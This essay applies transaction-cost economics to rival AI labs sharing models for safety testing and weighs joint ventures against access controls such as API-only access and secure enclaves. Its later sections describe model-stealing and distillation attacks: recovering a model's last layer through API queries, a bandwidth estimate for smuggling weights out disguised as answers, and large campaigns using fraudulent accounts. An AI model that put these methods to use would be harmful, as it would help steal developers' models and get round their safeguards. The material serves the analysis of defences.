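# Technical access controls as substitutes for joint ownership when AI labs share models

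## Why might two AI labs need a joint venture to share a model?

Competing firms that do research together face what economists call an appropriation hazard, the risk that a partner takes valuable knowledge and uses it beyond what the two sides agreed. One remedy is an equity joint venture, a separate company that the partners own together and use to run the shared work. Another is a technical access control, meaning hardware, software or a physical arrangement that limits what a partner can see, copy or run. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have reason to consider both because some research on a model's safety requires its developer to open the model to outsiders, and many of the outsiders with the right skills work for a rival.

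Suppose one lab, the tester, has written tests for whether a model will help a user break into a computer network or will mislead the people supervising it. The tester wants to run them on the newest model of a direct competitor, the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI carried out roughly this kind of exchange in 2025. The developer may learn of faults its own staff missed, and the tester finds out whether its tests work on a model it did not train. But the tester's engineers will also learn a good deal about what the rival model can do, the developer's engineers may learn what the tester looks for, and either lab could use what it learns in its next product.

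### What each lab puts at risk

The risk of sharing a model depends on what the developer hands over. A trained AI model consists mainly of a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer can instead keep the weights and offer API-only access, in which a tester sends inputs to the developer's servers and receives outputs through an application programming interface. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester also sees the weights or the computations inside the model.

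A tester with only API access can still copy the model's behaviour. With enough pairs of questions and answers, it could train its own model to imitate the rival's, a technique called distillation. The developer can log every query, but the logs may not prove distillation. Ten million questions about school mathematics would be suspicious in a test of cyberattack skills, but a thorough safety test also contains thousands of varied prompts, so less obvious copying could be hard to tell from legitimate testing. Similar answers from the two models prove little either, since both labs trained on much the same public internet, which now contains plenty of AI-written text.

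Handing over the weights exposes far more. The tester could run the model on its own machines, remove the safety training, or use the model to generate training data around the clock. The developer would find nothing missing, because copying leaves the original intact, and it could not take the copy back. If the tester sold the copied model to the public, the developer could compare the two models' answers and would probably have a legal case. To prove that the tester was using the copy internally, the developer would need a whistleblower or a court-ordered search.

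Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Safety researchers want them because they may contain signs of a problem that don't appear in the model's answer. A full set also reveals how many layers the model has and how wide they are, and it gives anyone training a copy more information to work from than text alone. Misuse would be very hard to prove, because an engineer who learns from the activations that a design works can build a similar one and plausibly claim to have thought of it independently.

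A tester with access to the training data could copy the files. The developer can plant distinctive strings in the data and check later whether the tester's models reproduce them, but the tester can filter or reword the text first, and it can say that it collected anything from the open web itself. The developer's choices about which sources to mix, in what proportions, and what to throw away may be worth more than the files, and one person can memorize them.

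With private test questions, the tester is the one at risk. A developer that gets hold of the questions can train its model on them, and the model will then pass without being any safer. A higher score doesn't prove that this happened, because real improvement would also raise it. The tester's best evidence would come from a second set of equally difficult questions that it had never shown to anyone. If the model does far better on the old set than on the new one, the developer probably trained on the old set.

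Research methods are the hardest asset to keep from a partner. They include the techniques a lab's staff use to find hidden faults in a model, the approaches they tried and dropped, and their sense of how to judge a borderline answer. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Once a partner's staff have learned it, a court cannot make them forget it. Sampson (2003), in *The Role of Lawyers in Strategic Alliances*, points out that a firm can transfer such assets by accident, just by seating key staff next to a partner's or allowing a site visit.

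### From contract to common ownership

Transaction-cost economics is the theory that firms choose the form of a deal that best limits the costs of bargaining, monitoring and opportunism. It goes back to Ronald Coase in 1937 and Oliver Williamson in the 1970s, and it was first used to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others. *Transaction Cost Theory*, a 2020 review by Hennart, Silverman, Cuypers and Ertug, sets out the theory's two assumptions about people. The first is that they have bounded rationality, meaning they try to act sensibly but cannot foresee or think through every contingency, so their contracts have gaps. The second is that some of them are opportunists, given to what Williamson called "self-interest seeking with guile".

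The theory needs both assumptions, because two labs that could foresee everything would write a contract covering everything, and two labs that always kept their word could agree to sort out surprises as they arose. Several management scholars have attacked the assumption of opportunism as false and even harmful, because it teaches managers to expect the worst of their partners. Hennart and Silverman reply that the theory requires only that a few firms cheat occasionally and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. They are also interested in a milder assumption, bounded reliability, which Alain Verbeke and Nathan Greidanus proposed in 2009. It holds that partners mostly make promises in good faith and break them later because their priorities have changed. That seems a realistic worry about AI labs, since a lab might sincerely promise not to train on a rival's outputs and then break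 the promise months later because it has fallen badly behind.

The theory places deals on a range from market to hierarchy. In a market, independent firms trade under a contract, and a firm that dislikes the terms can leave. Hierarchy is governance by ownership and managerial authority, where a boss can settle a dispute by giving an order. Alliances fall in between. A contractual alliance, such as a licence or a joint research agreement without a jointly owned company, is closer to the market. An equity joint venture is closer to hierarchy, and a merger of the two labs would be full hierarchy.

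Williamson's main reason for moving towards hierarchy was asset specificity. If a supplier builds a plant that is useful to only one customer, that customer can force the price down by threatening to leave. Two labs sharing a model hardly have this problem, because the tester can adapt its tests to somebody else's model. Their problem is leakage, which scholars of business strategy, including Joanne Oxley, later brought into the theory. *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances* (Oxley, 1997) applied the theory to partners who might misuse each other's technology, and the abstract of its 2009 reprint treats specific assets as just one example of a wider class of contractual hazards.

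### How joint ownership restrains a partner

Suppose now that the tester and the developer set up a company, each own half of it, and put the model and the tests into it. The standard explanation of why the tester would behave better than under a contract comes from Gary Pisano's work on biotechnology. As *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) summarises it, shared ownership brings the partners' incentives closer together, and the disclosure that joint venture partners owe each other makes monitoring easier.

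A little algebra shows how the two effects work. Let *g* be what the tester would gain by misusing the developer's knowledge, *p* the probability that the developer could prove it, and *D* the damages that the tester would then have to pay. Under a contract alone, cheating pays whenever

*g* > *pD*.

For most of what labs might share, *p* is small, for the reasons already given. Now let the tester own a share *s* of a joint venture that would lose value *L* if the tester cheated. Cheating pays only if

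*g* > *pD* + *sL*.

In an invented example, misuse is worth $100 million to the tester, the developer has a 10% chance of proving it, and damages would be $300 million. Under a contract, the expected penalty is only $30 million, so the tester cheats. If the tester also owned half of a joint venture that would lose $200 million because of the misuse, cheating would cost it another $100 million, and the total of $130 million would exceed the gain. Better monitoring would also help. If it raised the chance of proof to 25%, the expected damages alone would be $75 million.

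The agreements that Sampson collected from American securities filings and other sources show how joint ventures are governed in practice. Every equity joint venture has a board with members from all the partners, through which each partner can see the work and often veto decisions. In the venture between SICPA Industries and Flex Products, a committee with equal numbers from both firms had to approve every task unanimously. Day-to-day management is usually independent of the partners. Parlex Corporation and Shanghai Radio Factory, for example, agreed that their flexible printed circuit venture would pay its own general manager.

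A joint venture can also become the employer of its partners' staff and the owner of their assets. When Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries formed a venture to make disk-drive parts, the staff Sumitomo sent became the venture's employees, and Sumitomo could recall one only if both that employee and the venture's president consented. Technology that a partner contributes may become the venture's legal property until the venture dissolves. In a similar venture between two AI labs, researchers handling the model would answer to the venture's managers, and the venture could hold the model or a licence to it.

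A joint venture can also make it easier to punish a partner. The board of a venture between Diodes Incorporated and a Shanghai electronics company could suspend profit distributions for the sake of the venture's long-term growth. Sampson suggests that such clauses could be used to punish a partner that contributes too little or does poor work. Partners could write a similar penalty into an ordinary contract, but it would be harder to enforce because no separate company would hold the money.

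Joint ownership also settles who makes decisions about the model in situations the contract does not cover. Lawyers and economists call the right to make such decisions about an asset the residual control right. Suppose that halfway through the project, the tester's staff want to retrain the model to see whether a fault gets worse, but the agreement does not cover retraining. If the labs have only a contract, they must renegotiate, and either can hold out for better terms. In a joint venture, the managers can decide or refer the question to the board, and nobody has to prove to a judge what the agreement meant.

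Sampson reports that joint ventures cost far more on average to negotiate, set up and administer than contracts, and that joint decisions are slower. The restraints are also imperfect, because employees who expect to return to a parent firm have less reason to put the venture first, and they take what they have learned back with them.

In a safety research venture, the term *sL* may also be too small to deter cheating. A venture that only looks for dangerous behaviour in models sells nothing, so its board has no profits to withhold. A cheating partner would lose its part of the future research results and some goodwill. If that loss came to $20 million in the example above, a half share would add only $10 million to the expected $30 million in damages, and cheating would be profitable again. A safety venture would have to rely mostly on monitoring and the managers' authority, unless the labs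 gave it more profitable work.

### The evidence from earlier alliances

The founding study is Pisano's *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989), on alliances in biotechnology. Sytch and Bubenzer (2008), in *Research on Strategic Alliances in Biotechnology*, report its best-known result, that a pharmaceutical company was more likely to take an ownership stake in an alliance, and less likely to rely on a contract, when few other firms had the expertise it wanted. This fits the theory, since a partner who is hard to replace can demand new terms at a bad time. Pisano also found more use of equity in alliances that combined several kinds of activity, which are harder to monitor. Because Pisano grouped minority shareholdings with joint ventures, the results give AI labs evidence about ownership ties in general but provide less evidence about joint ventures in particular.

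Oxley's 1997 article comes closer to the problem of leakage. It ranks types of alliance from market-like to hierarchical and compares them across a large sample of alliances between firms. Its statistical model uses three categories, of which joint ventures are the most hierarchical. Firms chose more hierarchical forms when the technology was hard to specify in a contract and when the partners' joint activities covered a wider range, which makes monitoring harder. For a lab trying to define "misuse of our methods" in a contract, the finding about specification matters most.

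Both studies record what managers chose, but neither measures how much knowledge leaked afterwards. They show that firms act as though ownership protects them, which is weaker than evidence that it does. The managers may have been right, since they had money at stake and knew their partners.

Competition between partners does not reliably predict whether they choose a joint venture. *Technological flows and choice of joint ventures in technology alliances* (García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda, 2008) tabulates earlier studies of that choice. Some, including Oxley (1997), found that competition had no significant effect, while others found effects in opposite directions. The fact that two AI labs compete is therefore not enough to show that they need joint ownership.

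Joint ventures had also stopped being the usual way to organise research by the late 1990s. García-Canal and colleagues cite a count by John Hagedoorn in which they fell from 90% of new research partnerships in 1970 to less than 10% in 1998. Joint ventures were more common where partners did more than research. Of 919 alliances that firms in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics announced in 1996, Sampson counts 378 joint ventures, or 41%, and manufacturing was their most frequent activity.

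Research alliances in biotechnology have nearly all the features that should push firms towards ownership, including inexperienced partners, complex knowledge and few substitutes. Yet Sytch and Bubenzer note that biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms rely exceptionally heavily on contracts for joint research. They suggest that firms facing an uncertain technology want to be able to leave easily, and that strong intellectual property law makes licensing safer. AI labs surely want an easy exit too, because their models go out of date within months. But the law protects them less well. A drug company can patent a molecule and publish it, whereas labs protect their weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret, and secrecy is very hard to restore after a leak.

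### What the theory implies for frontier labs

Frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers, so a lab that copied a rival's advance could profit from it directly. Part of what the labs know is tacit, and much of the rest is hard to describe in a contract precisely enough for a judge to tell use from misuse. In the inequality, *g* is large and *p* is small. Transaction-cost economics therefore suggests joint ownership when labs cooperate closely, though Oxley and Sampson warn that even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors enough for them to share freely.

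The prediction is different for a narrower exchange. García-Canal and colleagues argue that a joint venture is necessary only where the flow of technology between the partners makes it hard to supervise the work or divide the proceeds. They sorted technology alliances by who transfers what and whether the partners develop anything new, then confirmed their hypotheses with data on 2,853 alliances from 1992 to 1999, each with at least one European member.

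The simplest case in their scheme is a one-way transfer of an existing technology with no joint research, where they expect a contract listing the permitted uses to be enough. An agreement is harder when two firms swap existing technologies to combine them, because nobody can say how much each contributed to the result. When partners start research with no existing technology to build on, the work is hard to supervise because they cannot specify in advance what it will involve.

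A lab running its tests on a rival's finished model is close to the simplest case. One lab provides the tests and the other provides access to the model, but there are no earnings to divide, and both know roughly what the work will involve. Two labs pooling their researchers to invent a new way of supervising AI systems would be much closer to the hardest case. According to the theory, the first pair should sign a contract, and the second should consider forming a joint company.

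However, the advice to rely on a contract holds only if intellectual property law protects the technology's owner well enough, as García-Canal and colleagues assume. This is doubtful for models, tests and methods that depend on secrecy. A joint venture makes a partner less willing to misuse what it has learned and more likely to be caught. Access controls instead limit what the partner can learn or carry away, which reduces *g* and makes protection depend much less on proving misuse. If the weights never leave the developer's servers and the test questions never reach the developer's staff, the two labs may not need joint ownership to prevent misuse. Which protective functions of joint ownership can technical controls take over, for which of the things that labs share, and what would still require a jointly owned company?

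## When does one safeguard replace another?

Suppose the tester and the developer already have a contract and are considering a joint venture. The gain from the venture is how much it reduces the developer's expected loss from misuse, minus the cost of setting it up and running it. Call this gain *G* if the labs use no technical controls and *G*′ if they already use one. The venture and the control are substitutes if *G*′ is smaller than *G*, because the control makes the venture less valuable, and complements if *G*′ is larger.

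Two safeguards can be substitutes and still both be worth buying. A good lock leaves fewer burglaries for an alarm to prevent, yet plenty of shops sensibly have both. A technical control replaces a joint venture only if the venture would have been worth its cost without the control and is not worth its cost with it:

*G* > 0 > *G*′.

### Ability and motive

A lab will misuse a partner's knowledge only if it can take that knowledge and wants to. Access controls limit its ability to do so, while equity, meaning a share in the joint venture, mainly reduces its motive, since a part-owner loses money when the venture does. A joint venture can also limit access, because its managers can decide who sees what, but they could impose the same restriction under a contract.

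In his version of transaction-cost economics, Oliver Williamson similarly distinguishes the size of a contractual hazard from the safeguard the parties set against it. When a supplier's plant suits only one customer, the customer can offer safeguards, such as penalties for leaving early or an agreement to arbitrate. At the extreme, the two firms can merge. If the customer offers nothing, the supplier charges more to cover the risk.

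The customer can also reduce the hazard itself. In the lecture for the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, Williamson (2018) notes that asset specificity is a "design variable". The firms can redesign the product to need less specialised equipment, though it will then perform somewhat worse. An access control is a similar redesign that reduces leakage instead of the need for specialised equipment. It also reduces performance, because a test that requires access to a model's internals cannot run through an interface that returns only text.

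Williamson predicts that firms choose the cheapest form of governance for each transaction. If they do, an access control affects the choice by changing the transaction, not by serving as another form of governance alongside a joint venture. An ordinary contract may then be the cheapest way to govern the changed transaction.

### A worked example

Let the developer's expected loss be

ability × motive × value at stake.

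Ability is the chance that the tester could take the knowledge, and motive is the chance that it would if it could. All figures below are invented, and money is in millions of dollars.

Suppose a developer is about to share model weights worth 100. If ability is 0.8 and motive is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. Equity would halve the motive and reduce the expected loss to 20. Since equity costs 12, the developer would gain 8 on net and should buy it.

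Now the developer puts the weights in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory is encrypted even against the machine's operator. The enclave cuts ability to 0.1 and the expected loss to 5. Equity would still halve the motive, but that would now save only 2.5. The joint venture is no longer worth its cost of 12, so the enclave has replaced it.

The enclave does not protect ideas that the tester's engineers learn in meetings. Suppose those ideas are worth 60 and the tester has a 0.7 chance of being able to take them. This adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.5 × 60 = 21. Equity halves the motive to misuse both ideas and weights, so it now saves 10.5 on the ideas and 2.5 on the weights. With a total saving of 13, equity is once again worth buying.

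| What the developer exposes | Loss without equity | Loss with equity | Equity saves | Gain after its cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no enclave | 40 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Weights in an enclave | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| Weights and ideas, no enclave | 61 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| Weights in an enclave, and ideas | 26 | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The enclave lowers the gain from equity by 17.5 whether or not ideas can leak, so the two are substitutes in both cases. But the enclave replaces equity only when the weights are the only thing to protect.

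Equity costs 12 and halves whatever loss remains, so it is worthwhile only if the remaining loss is above 24. If only the weights are at risk, a fairly poor enclave can replace equity, because it only has to reduce ability from 0.8 to below 0.48. If ideas can leak too, they account for 21 of the 24, and the enclave would have to reduce ability to below 0.06. How good the enclave must be therefore depends heavily on losses it does not prevent. The result is also sensitive to guesses about those losses. If the ideas were worth 50 instead of 60, equity would save 11.25, which is less than it costs.

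Multiplying ability by motive treats the two as independent, which is a simplification. In the earlier example of a cheating tester, the expected damages were $30 million. If an enclave cut the tester's gain from cheating below that amount, it would remove the tester's motive along with most of its ability, and the contract alone would deter it. But a tester that cannot get the weights may try harder to get the ideas. If its motive to misuse ideas rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the saving from equity in the last row of the table would rise from 13 to 19.3.

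Labs might also respond to an enclave by sharing more. If the weights are in the enclave and nothing else leaks, equity becomes worth its cost once the value at stake passes 480. The two safeguards become complements only above 800, because the value at stake has to grow more than eightfold to make up for an eightfold fall in ability. Labs that felt safe enough to share their newest model instead of an old one might conceivably pass that threshold.

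### How dividing knowledge can make loyalty cheaper

The worked example holds the cost of equity at 12, but a partner that can take less may also need a smaller incentive to behave. This happens in the model in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2014), where a firm has a valuable secret that the law does not protect. The firm has to share the secret with the people who work on its product, but it can split the product into modules so that each person needs to know only one part.

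In the eighteenth century, Frederick Augustus II of Saxony divided the secret of making porcelain between two people to keep a European monopoly on it. He had imprisoned the inventor in a fortress at Meissen. When the inventor was close to death, Frederick Augustus ordered him to teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the secrets of the glaze. Michelin did much the same with steel-belted radial tyres in the 1960s. It made the belts and the tyres in separate processes and did not rotate staff between them, so only a handful of senior managers knew the whole method.

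In the model, a fraction *t* of the employees would never betray the firm, and the rest will leave and set up a competitor if it pays. The firm cannot tell which are which. Its monopoly is worth *V*, and if anyone defects, the old firm and the new one are each worth a fraction *α* of that. The firm can trust its staff and hope, or it can pay every employee as much as a defector would earn. (It can also license a competitor before hiring anyone, an option left out here.) If *n* people know each module, and each module has a value of its own, trusting them is worth

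[*t*ⁿ + *α*(1 − *t*ⁿ)]*V*,

because the monopoly survives only if all *n* are trustworthy. Paying them is worth

(1 − *αn*)*V*.

Take a firm with 12 employees and a monopoly worth 100. Half of all employees are trustworthy, and competition would leave each of two firms worth 5. The formulas then give these values:

| Modules | People who know each | Value if the firm trusts them | Loyalty payments | Value if the firm pays | Gain from paying |
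|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.9 | 20 | 80 | 69.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 52.5 | 5 | 95 | 42.5 |

Splitting the secret into three modules nearly doubles the gain from paying staff for loyalty, so the two safeguards are complements. If the firm relies on trust alone, someone will still almost certainly defect, but the cost of buying everyone's loyalty falls from 60 to 20. Splitting the secret further, into twelve modules, makes the two safeguards substitutes. Trust alone then works about half the time, so there is less defection for the payments to prevent.

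The same thing could happen with equity. In the earlier example, the tester would have to own more than 35% of the venture to make cheating unprofitable. If an access control cut its possible gain from cheating from $100 million to $50 million, a share of just over 10% would be enough. A moderately good control could make a small stake attractive where an equal partnership had been too expensive, while a very good one would make any stake unnecessary.

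The people in the model are mainly employees. When the partner is a rival lab, its evaluators are a close-knit group, since they share an employer. Baldwin and Henkel show that if members of such a group work on different modules, they can pool what they know and undo much of the protection. A developer would therefore gain little by showing half of a secret to each of two evaluators from the same lab. It would have to keep one half away from that lab altogether.

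Division also fails when a part is valuable without the rest. IBM sold the modules of its System/360 computers separately, with interfaces that other firms could connect to. Employees left in large numbers to join start-ups, some of which made disk drives and printers that plugged into IBM's machines. These employees did not need to know how to build the whole computer. A lab that hides a model's weights but answers unlimited questions may have a similar problem, because a partner can use the answers without seeing the weights.

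### Narrower alliances as a precedent

Long before anyone built an enclave, firms could limit what partners saw by restricting alliance scope, the range of activities the partners carry out together. Oxley and Sampson tested whether firms use narrow scope in place of joint ownership. Their data cover 208 research and development alliances that began in 1996 and involved at least one company in telecommunications equipment or electronics. Of these, 63% were limited to research and development, while the rest added joint manufacturing, joint marketing or both. Only 20% were equity joint ventures.

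Narrowing an alliance's scope is the closest studied analogue of an access control, because both limit a partner's ability to copy without changing its motive. Partners that only do research together can often divide the project, work separately and combine the results at the end, while partners that also run a factory together have to show each other how they operate. But a firm narrows an alliance by giving up some of the joint work, whereas an enclave is meant to let that work go ahead with less exposure.

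Oxley and Sampson expected direct competitors to choose narrower alliances, since a competitor can do the most damage with what it learns. They tested this with a probit model, a standard regression for outcomes with two possible values. They counted partners as product-market competitors if they had the same main industry, and as geographic-market competitors if they had headquarters in the same country.

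Partners from the same country were clearly less likely to go beyond research. Sharing an industry had a weaker effect, which was significant only at the 10% level in the basic model and disappeared when the model also estimated the choice of a joint venture. Marketing accounts for much of the pattern. Of the 37 alliances that added marketing but not manufacturing to research, none linked firms in the same industry, compared with 15% of the alliances limited to research. Joint manufacturing seems to have depended more on whether the partners understood similar technology.

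Scope depended on the partners' competitive position as well as on fear of leakage. Alliances tended to be broader when no partner appeared on a magazine's list of leading technology companies. Oxley and Sampson suggest that lagging firms will expose more of what they know for a chance to overtake the leaders. Two struggling AI labs might do the same, and they would then be less inclined to protect their knowledge even though more of it was exposed.

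The main test of substitution estimates an alliance's scope and governance together and lets each affect the other. Partners who kept to research had less need of joint ownership and were less likely to form a joint venture. Partners in a joint venture were also willing to do a broader range of work together. The relationship was strong for manufacturing but absent for marketing, which competitors avoided doing jointly whatever form their alliance took.

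This is good evidence that managers treat narrow scope and joint ownership as alternatives, but it does not show that *G*′ is less than *G*. Oxley and Sampson call the two substitutes because they do similar jobs, and accept that firms may use both. Their study, like the earlier ones, does not measure how much knowledge leaked. Joint manufacturing may also go with joint ventures simply because a shared factory needs an owner. Oxley and Sampson also cannot entirely rule out antitrust law as an explanation for competitors' caution. They argue that it would have discouraged joint ventures more consistently than it discouraged broad scope, but in their simple model of governance, firms in the same industry did avoid joint ventures.

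Narrow scope also leaves a good deal exposed. Oxley and Sampson list five kinds of information that a partner can pick up:

- hints about strategy and about which ideas are feasible
- data for comparing the partners' performance
- the names of key staff to hire away
- written knowledge such as formulas and designs
- tacit skills and routines

They consider the first three more or less unavoidable in any research alliance. An enclave could protect a model's weights very well and still let a rival learn how capable the model is, which researchers matter and what they are working on. That information may be very valuable to labs in a close race.

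### Would rivals have chosen joint ownership anyway?

The case for replacing joint ownership with access controls assumes that the labs would otherwise form a joint venture. That is doubtful if, as Oxley and Sampson warn, even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors enough. Their results on governance support this doubt more strongly than they expected. In the simple model, firms in the same industry were less likely than others to choose a joint venture, even after controlling for alliance scope. The finding held in only some of the joint estimates and rests on only about 28 alliances between firms in the same industry, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if joint ownership were the usual remedy for rivalry.

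Suppose the tester in the worked example is instead a fierce competitor with a motive of 0.9, which equity reduces only to 0.8. Without an enclave, equity lowers the expected loss on the weights from 72 to 64. That saves 8 but costs 12, so *G* is negative and the developer would not buy the equity. An enclave that cuts ability to 0.1 reduces the loss from 72 to 9, but it does not replace a joint venture, because the developer would not have formed one anyway.

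Without an access control, labs like these would realistically share less or nothing at all. The developer might show the tester only a few prepared answers from the model, or decline to take part. It should therefore judge the control by how much research it makes possible; the money saved on a joint venture hardly matters. Treating the control as a substitute for joint ownership is more useful where equity would have changed the partners' behaviour enough to justify its cost, perhaps because the labs compete in only part of their business or expect to earn a good deal from the venture.

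### The price of too much hierarchy

If a lab installs a control that makes joint ownership unnecessary, keeping the joint venture as a precaution could be expensive. Sampson's *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (2004) estimated how much firms lose by choosing the wrong form of alliance. It studied 464 research alliances in the telecommunications equipment industry that began between 1991 and 1993, of which 65 were joint ventures and 399 were contracts to pool resources.

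Sampson first used features such as the number of partners and the strength of the legal system in their home countries to estimate how likely each alliance was to be a joint venture, and treated a high probability as a sign of high contractual hazards. Sampson then counted each firm's patents over the following four years, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. After a statistical correction for the fact that firms do not choose their form of alliance at random, Sampson could estimate how a typical firm with the "wrong" form would have done with the other one.

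In low-hazard alliances, a typical firm could expect a weighted count of 107 patents under a contract, but only 26 if it had chosen a joint venture. In high-hazard alliances, it could expect 113 in a joint venture and 109 if it had relied on a contract. Using a joint venture where a contract would do therefore reduced expected patents by about three-quarters, while using a contract where a joint venture was warranted reduced them by about 4%. These figures leave out alliances with middling hazards, but including them changes the results only slightly. Sampson suggests that bureaucracy slows decisions and discourages unusual ideas, which would be especially harmful in research.

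For AI labs, this implies that a joint venture that made sense without an enclave could become a serious burden once one is in place. The size of the penalty is less certain, because the patents belong to the whole firm, not just the alliance, and joint ventures may have taken on longer projects whose results came after the four years. Patent counts are also a poor measure of theft, since a firm that lost its secrets to a partner could go on patenting, and the partner might even patent more. Leaked weights could likewise harm a developer that kept inventing at the same rate.

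The penalty for relying on a contract in a risky alliance may also have been small because partners kept their work apart. Sampson suggests that they may have divided the research into separate stages, with each firm responsible for its own, even where the agreement did not require it. If so, many of these firms already had an informal access control, and the small penalty would be a poor guide for labs that share everything and rely on the contract alone.

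## What does API-only access protect?

API-only access is the simplest technical control. It applies the more general idea of structured access, which lets outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) first set out this idea.

Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that shares the model file gives away both, and holding back part of the release rarely helps. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. An API lets people use a model without giving them the file to inspect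 or copy.

Shevlane mainly wanted to stop people from using powerful models to do harm. But a user who can copy a model can remove the restrictions on its use, so structured access also has to prevent copying, which is what a developer fears from a rival.

### What the developer controls

A developer that runs the model itself keeps controls that it would lose by sending the tester the model's weights. The tester has to log in, so the developer knows who is sending queries and can limit their number. The developer can also record every prompt and answer, search the log for signs of copying, and choose what to send back, such as only the final answer without the reasoning behind it. It can end the arrangement at any time, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models.

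After the developer cuts off access, the tester still has the answers it saved, so the developer also needs a contract that limits how the tester may use them. Frontier labs' standard terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that unauthorised distillation often breaks a developer's terms.

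Such terms suit an ordinary customer better than a rival lab testing the model. Every model the tester builds competes with the developer's, so a blanket ban could stop it from using the test results to fix the same fault in its own model. A contract for a joint safety test would have to permit such fixes and still forbid copying, and that distinction would be hard to draft.

The log and the power to cut off access provide some of the oversight that a joint venture's board would, because the developer can monitor the tester and punish it without going to court. But a board can see into the shared project, while the log records only what passes through the interface, so the developer can't see what the tester does with the answers it gets.

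### Could the weights leak out through the answers?

Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so that the whole file is 1 terabyte (TB). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes. If the developer allows the tester ten million output tokens a day, the answers can carry at most

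10,000,000 × 2.2 bytes = 22 MB a day.

At that rate, 1 TB would take about 45,000 days, or 124 years.

Even this calculation overstates the danger from a tester, who has no known way to make a model recite all its weights. It applies better to a thief who has broken into the developer's servers and is smuggling the weights out disguised as answers. If those answers had to look like normal text, they would carry far less than 17.6 bits per token, so the theft would take even longer. However, the protection depends on the quota. With ten billion tokens a day instead of ten million, the minimum time would fall to about 45 days.

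This protection also depends on the API returning only text. Suppose the tester wants the internal activations from one layer of the model, and the layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, or 20 KB. At ten million tokens a day, the channel would carry 200 GB a day, or 1 TB in five days. Those activations would not give the tester a working copy of the model, but the developer could no longer rule out copying from the volume of data alone. It would need other reasons to believe that nobody was using the channel to smuggle out weights.

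Shevlane suggests a way to study a model's internals without releasing them. The tester uploads its analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. If the tool reduced each token's activations to one two-byte score, ten million tokens would produce only 20 MB of results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* similarly recommends a special research API, because the access researchers need varies greatly by type of study.

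### How researchers recovered one layer

A developer can also give away part of a model by accident. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using only the ordinary API. This layer turns a model's internal state, one or two thousand numbers in these models, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because there are far fewer numbers than tokens, the scores follow a pattern. With enough scores, the researchers could work out how many numbers the internal state contained and then reconstruct the layer, though only up to a change of coordinates.

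The queries cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the width of the layer, which cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment. It confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

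Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. In the trillion-weight example, that layer would hold 200,000 × 10,000 = 2 billion weights, or 0.2% of the model. But OpenAI wanted to keep the width secret, and anyone could have recovered it for a few hundred dollars. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn more generally that access to one component of a model may reveal another.

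The attack relied on two minor API features, one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and another that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, such as refusing requests that used both features at once, which would make the attack ten times as expensive. Most of these defences also restrict honest users, such as researchers who used the second feature to steer a model's output.

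### Copying abilities without the weights

A rival that wants to match the developer's model can distill it instead of stealing the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

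If the answers in DeepSeek's total of 150,000 averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would come to 150 million tokens. The tester in the earlier example could collect that many in 15 days. They would hold at most 330 MB of information, about 0.03% of the size of the weights. A quota that makes copying the weights take more than a century could therefore let out a useful set of training data in about two weeks.

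Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
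| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. A busy software company could make that many requests from one account, so per-account limits do little against a lab that can keep opening new accounts.

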